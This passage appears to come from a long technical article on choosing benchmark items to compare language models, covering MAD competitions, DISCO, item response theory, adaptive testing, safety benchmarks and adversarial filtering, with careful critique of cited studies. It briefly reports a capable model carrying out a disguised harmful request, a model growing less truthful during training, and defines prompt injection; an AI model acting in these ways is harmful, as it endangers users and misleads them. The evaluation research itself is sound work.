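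To check the method, Feng and colleagues ranked seven of the models on mathematics problems derived from GSM8K and compared the result with the models' accuracy on GSM8K itself. The two rankings differed only in the order of the last two models, which scored 13.5% and 11.3%. With randomly chosen problems, the model with the second-best accuracy came fifth. The method used 10 problems for each pair of models, so ranking seven models required 210 human judgments, although Feng and colleagues attribute the match to "just 10 optimally selected samples".

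It is less clear what the competition measured for writing tasks. Most of the selected instructions were open-ended requests, such as writing a short story, where responses normally vary widely. The judges tended to prefer longer, more detailed responses. GPT-4-Turbo, which came first, averaged 455 words, and ChatGLM3-6B, which came last, averaged 221. Selecting instructions by the distance between responses guarantees that the responses differ, but not that they differ in quality.

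A study from January 2026 extends the method to *reward models*, which score a language model's responses so that developers can train it towards the responses people prefer. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, took 1,000 prompts, generated five responses to each with different language models, and had ten reward models score them all. After rescaling each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1, they measured the disagreement between reward models A and B over responses 1 and 2 as

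|(*A*₁ − *A*₂) − (*B*₁ − *B*₂)|.

If A prefers the first response by 0.6 and B prefers the second by 0.3, the discrepancy is 0.9. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which response was better on 450 items, ten for each of the 45 pairs. In a sample of 200 items, its choices matched the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

The best reward model agreed with the judge on 91.6% of its items and the worst on 24.9%, but these scores are relative to the other models tested, not absolute. When two reward models prefer opposite responses, the judge must side with exactly one of them, so the average agreement has to be about 50%. The ten published figures average 49.9%. Adding a weak competitor would raise the other models' agreement without improving any of them.

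The ranking differed substantially from the one on RewardBench 2, an established test with a fixed set of items. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which came last in the competition, does much better on RewardBench 2. Luo, Cao and colleagues infer that fixed tests may overestimate how well reward models handle unfamiliar material. But their case studies allow another explanation. One prompt is about what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff. Both responses are correct that mass suicide by lemmings is a myth, but the reward model preferred the shorter one and the judge preferred the more comprehensive one. If many of the 450 items are like this, the new ranking partly measures whether a reward model shares the judge's preference for more detailed responses.

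### Predicting a full score from a hundred items

MAD needs few labels, but every model must run on the whole pool. When a test already has an answer key, running the model is often the main expense. Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues (2025) reduce that expense in *DISCO* by collecting many older models' answers to the full test and keeping the 100 items on which those models disagree most. Each new model then answers only these 100, and a predictor trained on the older models estimates its score on the full test.

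For a model with 32 billion parameters, the MMLU exam of about 14,000 questions takes 8.5 hours on one H100 graphics processor, while the 100 selected items take about four minutes. Running 385 older models on the whole exam would take 3,284 hours, and the shorter test would make up for that time only after 389 new models. However, leaderboards often publish the older models' answers.

DISCO's theoretical measure of disagreement is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. Suppose that each model in the pool assigns a probability to every answer option. The entropy of a set of probabilities, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, measures its uncertainty in bits. The divergence of the pool on an item is then

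entropy of the average probabilities − average entropy of each model's probabilities.

If half the models are certain of option A and half are certain of B, their average prediction is 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's own prediction has an entropy of zero. The divergence is the difference between the average's entropy and the models' mean entropy, so it is 1 bit. If every model gives A and B equal probability, both entropies are 1 bit and the divergence is zero. The measure therefore separates disagreement from shared doubt. It doesn't use the answer key, so an item that splits the models between two wrong answers ranks as high as one that splits them between a right and a wrong answer.

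Rubinstein and colleagues prove that this divergence equals the information that a model's answer to the item carries about the model's score. When a model is drawn at random from the pool, the information its answer gives about which model it is equals the entropy of the answer when the model is unknown, minus the average entropy once the model is known. This difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If no two models have the same score, the score identifies the model, so information about the model's identity is also information about its score.

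The proof assumes that every model is equally likely to be picked, that the choice of model is the only source of chance in the answers (or that any other chance is independent of it), and that all the scores are different. Ties on real leaderboards violate the last assumption, but it causes a deeper problem even when it holds, because it treats identifying a model as equivalent to estimating how good it is. Take a pool of four models and two items:

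| Model's score on the full test | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to item X | A | A | B | B |
| Answer to item Y | A | B | B | A |

Both items have a divergence of 1 bit. Before seeing any answer, the best guess at a model's score is 65%, with an average error of 10 points. The answer to X changes the guess to 55% or 75% and cuts the average error to 5 points. The answer to Y leaves the guess at 65% and the error at 10. X and Y together identify the model exactly, so Y can still help in combination with other items. But the proposition ranks items one at a time and does not show that the top 100 make the best set of 100, since many of them may split the pool the same way. It also concerns models drawn from the pool, whereas the method is meant to score a model outside it.

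The lowest error on MMLU came from a different measure, the *predictive diversity score*. It takes the highest probability that any model in the pool assigns to each answer option and adds these together. If every model is certain of its answer, the score is the number of different answers. When one of 100 such models disagrees with the rest, the score rises from 1 to 2, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.08 bits. Rubinstein and colleagues prove inequalities connecting the two measures, but for 100 models and a diversity score of 2, these only show that the divergence is between 0.0003 and 6.7 bits, and for a question with four options it can't exceed 2 bits anyway. Because these bounds are so loose, the case for this version of DISCO depends on its results.

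### How much the choice of items contributes

Rubinstein and colleagues used 424 language models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. They trained the predictor on models published before 13 January 2024 and tested it on about 40 later ones. The predictor compresses a model's *signature*, meaning its answer probabilities on all the chosen items, to fewer dimensions. A random forest, which averages the estimates of many decision trees, then predicts the model's score from the compressed signature. The results for MMLU are below. The error is the average difference between the predicted and true scores in percentage points, and the rank correlation compares the predicted order of the models with the true one.

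| Items | Estimate based on | Error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random | Share answered correctly | 3.45 | 0.916 |
| 100 random | Signature | 1.81 | 0.933 |
| 100 with most disagreement | Signature | 1.07 | 0.987 |
| 100 random | tinyBenchmarks formula | 2.79 | 0.922 |
| 100 representative | tinyBenchmarks formula | 2.08 | 0.927 |
| 150 from metabench | Ability estimate and share correct | 2.08 | 0.904 |

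The first and third rows differ in both the predictor and the items, so comparing them overstates the effect of choosing items by disagreement. With random items, switching to the signature predictor cuts the error by 1.64 points. Choosing the items by disagreement cuts it by another 0.74 points, or 31% of the total improvement. The choice of items matters more for the rank correlation, adding 0.054 compared with 0.017 from the predictor.

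On ImageNet, most of the improvement in error and rank correlation came from the predictor. It reduced the error from 3.03 to 0.86 points and raised the rank correlation from 0.652 to 0.944. Choosing the images by disagreement further reduced the error to 0.63 points and raised the correlation to 0.969.

The other methods in the table select items differently. The *anchor points* method, proposed by Vivek and colleagues in 2023, groups items on which the older models showed similar patterns of confidence. It takes one item from each group and weights it by the group's size. The tinyBenchmarks method groups items by which models got them right, or by properties estimated with item response theory, and can add a statistical correction for the unseen items. The metabench method draws many random subsets of items, tests how well each predicts the scores of held-out models, and keeps the best.

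All three select a subset that represents the whole test, but DISCO shows that a deliberately unrepresentative one can predict better. Metabench still had smaller errors than DISCO on two tests, though it used more items. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, its error was 0.80 points with 450 items, compared with 1.01 for DISCO with 100. On ARC, a set of school science questions, its error was 1.14 points with 150 items, compared with 1.47 for DISCO with 100. Grouping items can also make predictions less accurate. When tinyBenchmarks chose MMLU items by their item-response properties, its error was 3.25 points, compared with 2.79 when it used random items.

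Wider comparisons also suggest that researchers have overrated careful item selection. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks. A random sample of items combined with a regression outperformed most of them. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a few of a model's answers predict its performance on tasks it has not attempted, using 65 models and 163 tasks. With about 64 items or more, simple selection methods, including two versions of anchor points, did about as well as random choice. Only adaptive testing, which picks each item based on the model's earlier answers, stayed consistently ahead of them.

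Krumdick and colleagues also object to the usual way of grading these methods. In most studies, the score to be predicted includes the items used to predict it, so any method becomes perfect once it uses every item. This hardly matters when a method uses 100 of MMLU's 14,000 items, but 100 of Winogrande's roughly 1,300 items make up about 8% of what it has to predict.

### When the new model is unlike the pool

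DISCO can predict a new model's score only to the extent that older models with similar answers had similar scores. With a pool of 382 older models, its rank correlation on MMLU is 0.987. The correlation is 0.969 with 100 models and 0.844 with 30, which is below the 0.916 from scoring models on 100 random items. A pool of near-copies is little better than a small pool, because models that agree on everything provide no disagreement for selecting items. Rubinstein and colleagues found that they selected better MMLU items using a random 100 of their older models than using all of them, which they attributed to redundant models.

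The method also requires a probability for each option in a fixed set, so it does not apply to translation, summarisation or other free-form writing. Some commercial models do not provide these probabilities even for multiple-choice questions.

The most serious limitation is with models that are better than any in the pool. Zhang and colleagues conclude that prediction fails for these models, where it is most needed. All the methods they tested became less accurate, and few predicted performance better than the average score on a random sample of items. They devised a method that consistently beat this baseline, but only modestly.

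Rubinstein and colleagues ran a similar test by training on the weaker half of their models and predicting the best 30%. The strongest model in the training group scored 8.18 points below the weakest in the test group. DISCO's rank correlation fell to 0.892, compared with 0.874 for scoring models directly on random items. They regard such a gap as unrealistic because most new models are no better than the best existing ones. That is a fair answer for a developer checking hundreds of intermediate versions of a model, but not for someone who needs to know how good a new record-holder is.

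*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (November 2026) considers prediction from less complete data, where few older models have taken the test and those few have mostly answered different items. This includes the case in which the new model has answered no items from the test, so the prediction has to come from its responses to other tests.

### Why matching the old ranking is not a discovery

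A subset that reproduces the old ranking does not show anything the old score hid. DISCO is only meant to reproduce that score using fewer items. Even a perfect predictor would give Arcee-Blitz and Homer nearly equal scores, which would still hide the many questions that only one of them gets right. A tester who uses DISCO's items because models disagree on them, but reports only the predicted score, leaves out the information about where they disagree.

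Choosing items that separate models more clearly can widen the gaps between their scores without changing their ranking. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected 100-item subsets from six benchmarks, favouring items on which success rises sharply from the weaker to the stronger of six Qwen3 models. The gaps between neighbouring models were 2.9 times as large as on the full test for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and about six times as large for PopQA, a set of factual questions. On five of the six benchmarks, the subsets ranked the models exactly as the full test did. Such subsets are useful when a tester can run only 100 items, because they make a known ranking easier to see, but they don't reveal a new one.

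Hu and colleagues also used the same six models to choose the items and to demonstrate the result. When they used other models to choose the items, the subsets from MATH, a set of competition problems, no longer reproduced the full test's ranking reliably. Agreement with that ranking fell from 1 to between 0.72 and 0.75, on a scale where 0 means no association. The gaps between models were still wider than on the full test, but Hu and colleagues give no reason to think that the new order is better.

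Studies that aim to expose differences face the same ambiguity. Feng and colleagues cite agreement with the GSM8K ranking as evidence that their competition works, while Luo, Cao and colleagues cite disagreement with RewardBench 2 as evidence for theirs. Comparison with an existing ranking can't validate a method if both agreement and disagreement count in its favour. Repeating the competition on fresh items is more informative. Luo, Cao and colleagues ran theirs five times with different prompts and responses, and most reward models kept the same or a neighbouring place, whereas rankings from randomly selected items varied much more. The difference from the RewardBench 2 ranking is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the prompts. The judge's preferences could still be the cause, since they would affect every run.

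DISCO chooses items from an existing test, so it cannot reveal differences that appear only on material the test leaves out, such as the swapped sentences on which the copies of BERT diverged. A MAD competition can reveal such differences if its pool contains that material.

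## Item response theory: which items separate strong models from weak ones

Choosing items by disagreement, as DISCO does, ignores whether the models that get an item right are the better ones. *Item response theory* (IRT), which psychologists developed to analyse exams for people, takes this into account. It estimates an ability for every test-taker and a difficulty for every item from a single response matrix. Researchers now use it to choose informative items for language models and to compare models that have answered different items.

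### The two-parameter logistic model

The most common version gives the probability that a model answers an item correctly as

P = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

- θ is the model's *ability*.
- *b* is the item's *difficulty*, the ability at which a model has an even chance of getting it right.
- *a* is the item's *discrimination*, which sets how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability.

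If *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, a model with an ability of 1 is right 88% of the time and one with an ability of −1 is right 12%. With *a* = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%. Only the difference between θ and *b* matters, so adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. An ability of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, so researchers fix the scale by convention, often by setting the abilities to average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

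An item reveals most about a model's ability when the result is uncertain and depends strongly on ability. The *Fisher information* measures this:

I(θ) = *a*²P(1 − P).

| *a* | *b* | P at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

For a model with an ability of 0, one item with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 gives as much information as sixteen items with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, or about a hundred items with *a* = 2 that are much too hard for the model. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. A hundred items with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 therefore give a standard error of 0.1, compared with 0.4 for a hundred with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.

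*CalibratedRubric* (2026) notes that an item's information over the whole ability scale adds up to its discrimination, *a*. A steep item therefore provides more information in total, but has the drawback of concentrating it in a narrow range of ability. At θ = 3, for example, the item with *a* = 0.5 is almost four times as informative as the steep item with *b* = 0.

The item response model also changes how much each right answer counts. When every model takes the same items and the item parameters are fixed, a model's answers affect its ability estimate only through the sum of *a* over the items it got right. Accuracy gives each of those items a weight of 1. In the 1,000-item example, model A beat model B on 60 items and B beat A on 40. If *a* averages 0.5 on A's 60 items and 1.5 on B's 40, those items add 30 to A's sum and 60 to B's, so B gets the higher ability estimate despite its lower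 accuracy. On a shared test, a right answer to a hard item counts no more than a right answer to an easy item with the same discrimination.

### Disagreement is not discrimination

Suppose that ten models, numbered from strongest to weakest, answer two items, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
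| **Item S** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Item R** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Items S and R each separate 25 of the 45 pairs of models, the most any item can. On S, the stronger model is right in all 25 pairs. On R, the stronger model is right in 13 and the weaker in 12. The two-parameter model would give S a high discrimination and R a discrimination close to zero, so R would barely affect the ability estimates. A measure of disagreement gives both items the same score. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adapted DISCO to pass/fail results by ranking items on the entropy of the share of models that pass. This entropy is 1 bit for both S and R.

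An item can also discriminate well without causing much disagreement. If only the strongest of the ten models gets an item right, the item separates just nine pairs of models, but it may be one of the few that distinguish the best models from each other.

Two equally able models can also disagree by chance. If each independently answers an item correctly with probability P, they disagree on it with probability 2P(1 − P), which peaks at one half when P = 0.5. Among items with the same discrimination, those with the most Fisher information are therefore also the ones on which equally able models disagree most often.

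Item R is not necessarily bad. Models 1, 4, 5, 8 and 9 might share something the others lack, such as more training text in a certain language. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) cautions that a low correlation between an item and the total score may reflect a mixture of skills rather than an invalid item. Someone who wants to know how models differ, not just which is better, might learn more from R than from S.

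### Negative discrimination and the SQuAD leaderboard

When *a* is negative, the chance of a right answer falls as ability rises, which often means that the item is faulty. In *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021) fitted an IRT model that allowed negative *a* to the answers of 161 systems from the leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, on 11,873 questions. The lowest value, −9.63, belonged to the question "Why did the demand for rentals decrease?", to which the official answer is "demand for higher quality housing". But according to the passage, the number of good rental homes fell, not the demand for them. SQuAD 2.0 includes unanswerable questions, so a strong system might reasonably have declined to answer this one.

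Rodriguez and colleagues checked 60 questions by hand and found errors much more often among the ten with the most negative discrimination, though they agreed only modestly on what counted as an error. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used a related measure with 114 models, and 95% of the 200 items it ranked as most suspicious had wrong answer keys.

Wang, Wu and colleagues point out in *MetaEval* that weaker models may also outperform stronger ones by exploiting shortcuts. On a safety test, the more capable model could do worse because it understands a disguised harmful request well enough to carry it out. Many studies of language models, including that of Spagliardi and colleagues, force the discrimination *a* to be positive, so their fits cannot record such a reversal. The item gets a low *a* instead and hardly affects the result.

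Rodriguez and colleagues also tested whether ranking by ability is more reliable than ranking by accuracy. They drew two separate samples of questions, ranked the systems on each, and compared the rankings. The two rankings agreed more closely when based on ability than on accuracy, especially when the samples were small. They describe the improvement as modest, and it disappears when all the questions are used. The rank correlation between the development and test portions of SQuAD was then 0.950 for ability and 0.953 for accuracy.

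Rodriguez and colleagues show how agreement with the complete ranking grows as the number of questions increases. Most IRT-based ways of choosing questions beat random choice when few questions are used, but choosing the hardest questions did worse than random choice. Spagliardi and colleagues credit this study with showing that fewer than 10% of items determine most of a leaderboard, but it reports no such figure. The share of useful items depends on the test and the models.

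### Adaptive testing

An item's information depends on ability, so no single short test is best for every model. Adaptive testing, which some human exams use, solves this problem. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied it to language models:

1. Fit the two-parameter model to the results of existing models.
2. Give the new model the item with the most information at a starting estimate of its ability.
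3. Re-estimate its ability from all its answers so far.
4. Give it the unused item with the most information at the new estimate, then return to step 3 until it has answered the planned number of items.

They calibrated six benchmarks on 102 models and tested the method on six others, using 61 to 94 checkpoints saved during each one's training. The table compares the method with choosing items at random and scoring them by either accuracy or estimated ability. *Rank distance* is the average difference between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. *Total variation* measures how much a model's score jumps up and down during training, relative to its overall change. Lower is better for both.

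| Items and scoring | Rank distance, 10 items | 100 items | 500 items | Total variation, 10 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, accuracy | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Random, ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive, ability | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

With 100 items, scoring by ability improves the rank distance by 6.3 places, and choosing the items adaptively improves it by only another 1.9. Adaptive choice has a much larger effect on total variation, reducing it by 11.7, compared with 2.0 for the scoring. With 500 items, adaptive choice makes almost no difference to the rank distance. The method rarely selects items with known errors in their answer keys, because these items tend to have low discrimination. A set of 100 MMLU items chosen this way contained 0.01 such items on average, compared with 0.75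 in a random set.

Hofmann and colleagues report that even 50 adaptive items outperform accuracy on the full benchmarks. The advantage is slight for rank distance (8.8 against 9.1) and looks much larger for total variation (6.5 against 23.8). But the 23.8 is odd, because it is more than twice the 10.2 for 500 random items, and using more items should reduce noise. Total variation divides a curve's movement by the difference between its first and last scores, so a model that ends up near its starting score gets a very large value. A few such curves may account for the 23.8.

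Testing can stop once the standard error is small enough, rather than after a fixed number of items. For one model on HellaSwag, this took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stops when every pair of neighbours in the ranking differs with 95% confidence, and can report a tie if the budget runs out first. The method also handles scores between 0 and 1, such as ratings of a summary. On five text-generation tasks, it used 2% of the items, and its rankings of four new models at a time had a Kendall correlation of 0.75 with the full rankings, which means about one pair in eight was in the wrong order. The same number of items chosen at random gave a correlation 0.13 lower. These figures exclude calibration, which takes more work than the method saves until about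 70 models have been tested.

Adaptive tests are less useful for studying disagreement. Two models with different abilities answer mostly different items, so a tester can't count the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

### Benchmarks that are too easy for the best models

Because ability and difficulty are on the same scale, IRT can show whether a benchmark contains items at the level of the models it tests. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, fitted 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks with a method called PSN-IRT, which uses neural networks to estimate the parameters. It adds two parameters per item:

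P = *c* + (*d* − *c*)σ(*a*(θ − *b*)).

The *guessing rate* *c* is the chance that a model with very low ability answers the item correctly, and the *feasibility* *d* is the chance that a model with very high ability does.

Item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3.0. Items that are much too easy for a model provide little information about its ability. Without the two extra parameters, for example, an item with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 provides information of 0.07 about a model at θ = 3, compared with 1.0 for a model at θ = 1.

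Zhou and colleagues compared the models' benchmark rankings with rankings based on human preferences. Among the strong models, the ranking from all 41,871 items had a Kendall correlation of 0.24 with the human one, while the ranking from 1,000 items chosen for Fisher information had a correlation of 0.90. These values fit a comparison of seven models, which form 21 pairs. The full set would then have ordered 13 pairs the same way people did, and the chosen items 20. Choosing 1,000 items by discrimination alone left almost no variation in the strong models' scores, because those items sharply separate strong models from weak ones and all the strong models pass them.

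The estimates are based on little data. The study used 12 models, so it estimated four parameters for each item from at most 12 right-or-wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues checked that the parameters stayed similar when they refitted the method to random subsets of the items, but they used the same 12 models each time.

The formula may also partly explain why so few items appear hard. If even the best models miss an item, either a high difficulty, *b*, or a low feasibility, *d*, can explain the result. A low *d* means the item is nearly impossible at any ability. Twelve answers are too few to tell which explanation is right. TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond, two science tests, were among the three hardest benchmarks and had the lowest feasibility. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low feasibility to flawed questions, but some of those questions may have been too hard for the models of the time.

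### Six safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues applied the adaptive method of Hofmann and colleagues to six safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as right and an unsafe one as wrong. Ability then means a general tendency to respond safely. On one benchmark, WMDP-Bio, a wrong answer to a question about hazardous biology counts as safe, so a model can score well by knowing little biology.

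They repeatedly set aside ten models, calibrated the items on the rest, and compared the ten models' ranking on a few items with their ranking by safety score on the full benchmark. The table shows the smallest number of items tried at which the adaptive method reached a rank correlation of 0.90. It never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, so that row shows the number of items at which the search stopped.

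| Benchmark | All items | Items used | Adaptive | Most disagreement | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

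Where the adaptive method reached the threshold, it cut the number of items needed by 80% to 99.9%. But randomly chosen items did slightly better on HarmBench and much better on SafetyBench, where they reached 0.90 with about 556 items, or 5% of the benchmark. The adaptive method was ahead on SafetyBench only with very few items.

The most-disagreement column shows how much the difference between items S and R matters in practice. Ranking items by disagreement alone matched the adaptive method on Anthropic Red Team, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, but did clearly worse on AIR-Bench and WMDP-Bio. Apart from SafetyBench, those two benchmarks have the most variation in discrimination between items. Disagreement is therefore a reasonable substitute for discrimination when items discriminate about equally well.

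A correlation of 0.90 is a loose standard for ten models. If the first model swapped places with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on down the list, the correlation would still be 0.94. A short test can therefore meet the standard and still rank the wrong model as safest. The method also assigns little value to items that nearly every model handles safely, since they carry almost no Fisher information. This is sensible for ranking models but not for finding rare failures.

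Spagliardi and colleagues also argue that ability can distinguish models with similar safety scores. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models score above 0.95, yet their abilities range from 1.19 to 6.06. They write that models with scores of 0.957 and 0.999 look similarly safe but can differ by nearly five units in ability.

On 1,000 items, however, scores of 0.957 and 0.999 mean 43 unsafe responses from one model and 1 from the other. If the two models were equally likely to be the one that failed on each item where only one of them failed, the chance of a split this uneven would be less than one in 100 billion. The raw scores already separate the models, even though they look close.

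Much of the wider spread comes from the logistic formula, which stretches the ends of the scale. Converting the two scores to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), uses no information about individual items and still gives 3.1 and 6.9, a gap of 3.8. The formula stretches the scale most where the measurements are least precise. If all the items had *a* = 1 and the same difficulty, the standard error of ability would be about 0.16 for the model with 43 unsafe responses and about 1 for the model with one.

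IRT could separate models that have the same safety score but fail on items with different discriminations. To show that such differences are meaningful, researchers would need to test whether ability predicts safety on new prompts better than the raw score does. Spagliardi and colleagues instead judge their method by how well it reproduces the raw ranking, so any departure from that ranking counts as an error. The departures are small, with a rank correlation between ability and raw score of 0.97 to 1.00 on all six benchmarks.

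### When the assumptions fail

The two-parameter model assumes that a single ability accounts for performance on every item. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that this assumption may suit language models better than people, because language models share the training objective of predicting internet text. The evidence within single benchmarks is fairly favourable. Hofmann and colleagues fitted two to five abilities to each of their benchmarks and found no consistent improvement over a single ability.

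Assuming a single ability across benchmarks can hide a change that matters for safety. When Hofmann and colleagues fitted one ability to all six benchmarks together, Amber-6.7B's estimated ability on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose during training while its actual performance on the test fell. The fit emphasised the TruthfulQA items on which models improve as they improve generally, which concealed that this model was becoming less truthful. For their main results, they fitted each benchmark separately. Land and Bikel found milder departures from a single ability. Reward models did better on tests of preferences than their overall ability predicted, and worse on factual and mathematical questions. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait either, because a model can resist direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable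 to prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in material the model reads.

The same assumption limits what IRT can reveal about two models with equal abilities. IRT gives both models the same probability P of success on each item, so it attributes all their discordant items to chance. A discordance rate well above the average of 2P(1 − P) across items would be evidence that the models differ in some other way.

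Another assumption is *local independence*, which means that once a model's ability is known, its success on one item doesn't help predict its success on another. Several questions about the same passage can violate this, because a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Fisher information then counts the same evidence more than once. For example, if 100 items each provide an information of 1, the formula gives a standard error of 0.10. But if they are really 20 groups of five near-duplicates, and each model gets either all or none of the items in a group right, the true standard error is about 0.22. *CalibratedRubric* recommends checking for this with Yen's *Q*₃, which measures whether two items' results remain correlated after subtracting the IRT model's predictions.

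The models in the calibration pool should not be near-duplicates, since a family of copies would have too much influence on the item parameters. Hofmann and colleagues excluded fine-tuned and merged models for this reason. Land and Bikel chose their models so that every pair's results correlated below 0.8.

Adaptive testing also assumes that an item's parameters stay the same for models outside the pool. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this isn't guaranteed, because items may behave differently for different groups of test-takers. For example, a new model trained on an item's answer will be more likely to get that item right than its ability implies. Spagliardi and colleagues also warn against treating the parameters as fixed properties of the items.

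As with DISCO, the problem is worst for a model that is better than any in the pool. Items that every older model failed all get essentially the same maximum difficulty, although some may be only slightly harder than the rest of the test and others far harder. Hofmann and colleagues explain that an adaptive test of the new model quickly reaches these items, which then can't be ranked by difficulty, so they recommend refitting the parameters regularly with newer models.

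Their own test was fairly demanding in one respect, because they removed relatives of the six test models from the calibration pool. But it covered only models during pretraining, before developers train them to follow instructions. Spagliardi and colleagues chose their ten held-out models at random, so close relatives could remain in the pool. Their results therefore show how well the method works for models like those already tested, and it may work less well for a new generation.

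## Adversarial filtering: keeping the items that models get wrong

An item that every model fails does not help rank them, but a developer who wants a harder benchmark may still keep it. *Adversarial filtering* is a way to build a test by removing the items that a chosen model, the *filtering model*, gets right. The remaining items are hard for that model and usually for others too, so developers often use the method when existing tests become saturated.

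Methods such as the MAD competition select items on which models differ. An adversarial filter selects only items that models get wrong, and the choice of which models' failures to keep can determine the result. In the 1,000-item example, A and B both get 850 items right, A alone gets 60 right, B alone gets 40 right, and both fail the other 50. The table shows how several filters would change their scores.

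| Items removed | Items left | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 91% | 89% |
| Those A gets right | 90 | 0% | 44% |
| Those B gets right | 110 | 55% | 0% |
| Those either gets right | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| Those both get right | 150 | 40% | 27% |

Keeping only the items that model A gets wrong turns its two-point lead over the other model into a 44-point deficit, although neither model has changed. If only the items that both models get wrong are kept, both score zero and can't be ranked.

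ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, shows the same problem on real data. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) reports that the classifier EfficientNet-B7 scores 84.4% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 20.6% on these. But Wang and colleagues counted shared mistakes by VGG16BN and ResNet34 on 42% of the set, and those photographs can't help anyone choose between the two classifiers.

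### From SWAG to AFLite

SWAG (2018) and its successor HellaSwag (2019) were early language tests built this way. Each item describes a situation and asks which of several endings makes sense. Language models wrote the wrong endings, and the developers kept replacing them until the filtering model could no longer pick out the right one. Le Bras and colleagues point out that a model may pass such a test by learning to tell machine-written endings from human-written ones. Developers must also retrain the filtering model in every round, which takes a lot of computation.

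Adversarial NLI, from the same period, relied on human writers instead. They wrote pairs of sentences, learned immediately whether a model had correctly judged the relation between the two sentences, and had an incentive to fool it. The model was BERT-Large in the first of three rounds and the stronger RoBERTa-Large in the other two.

*WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", to build the Winogrande test. AFLite works on existing items and trains its large model only once. Le Bras and colleagues then applied it to other datasets, including SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. AFLite has five steps, given here with typical settings for SNLI:

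1. Train a language model such as RoBERTa on 10% of the items and set those items aside. Use the model to convert each remaining item into a vector, a list of numbers that represents it.
2. Train a simple linear classifier on the vectors of 40,000 randomly chosen items, and have it predict the answers to the others. Do this 64 times, with a new random choice each time.
3. Give each item a *predictability score*, which is the share of these predictions that were right. Only classifiers that did not train on the item count.
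4. Remove the 10,000 items with the highest scores, leaving any that score below 0.75.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the remaining items. Stop when fewer than 10,000 items reach 0.75, or when the set has shrunk to a chosen size.

If 60 classifiers predict an item's answer and 54 are right, the item's score is 0.9, which makes it a candidate for removal. The classifiers are deliberately simple. A classifier that can predict the answer to an item it has never seen must be using a pattern that many items share, and Le Bras and colleagues argue that such patterns are often accidents of how people wrote the data. For example, a version of RoBERTa that saw only the second sentence of each SNLI pair still gave the right label 72.0% of the time, although the label is supposed to depend on both sentences. After filtering, its accuracy fell to 48.5%, still above the 33.3% expected from guessing.

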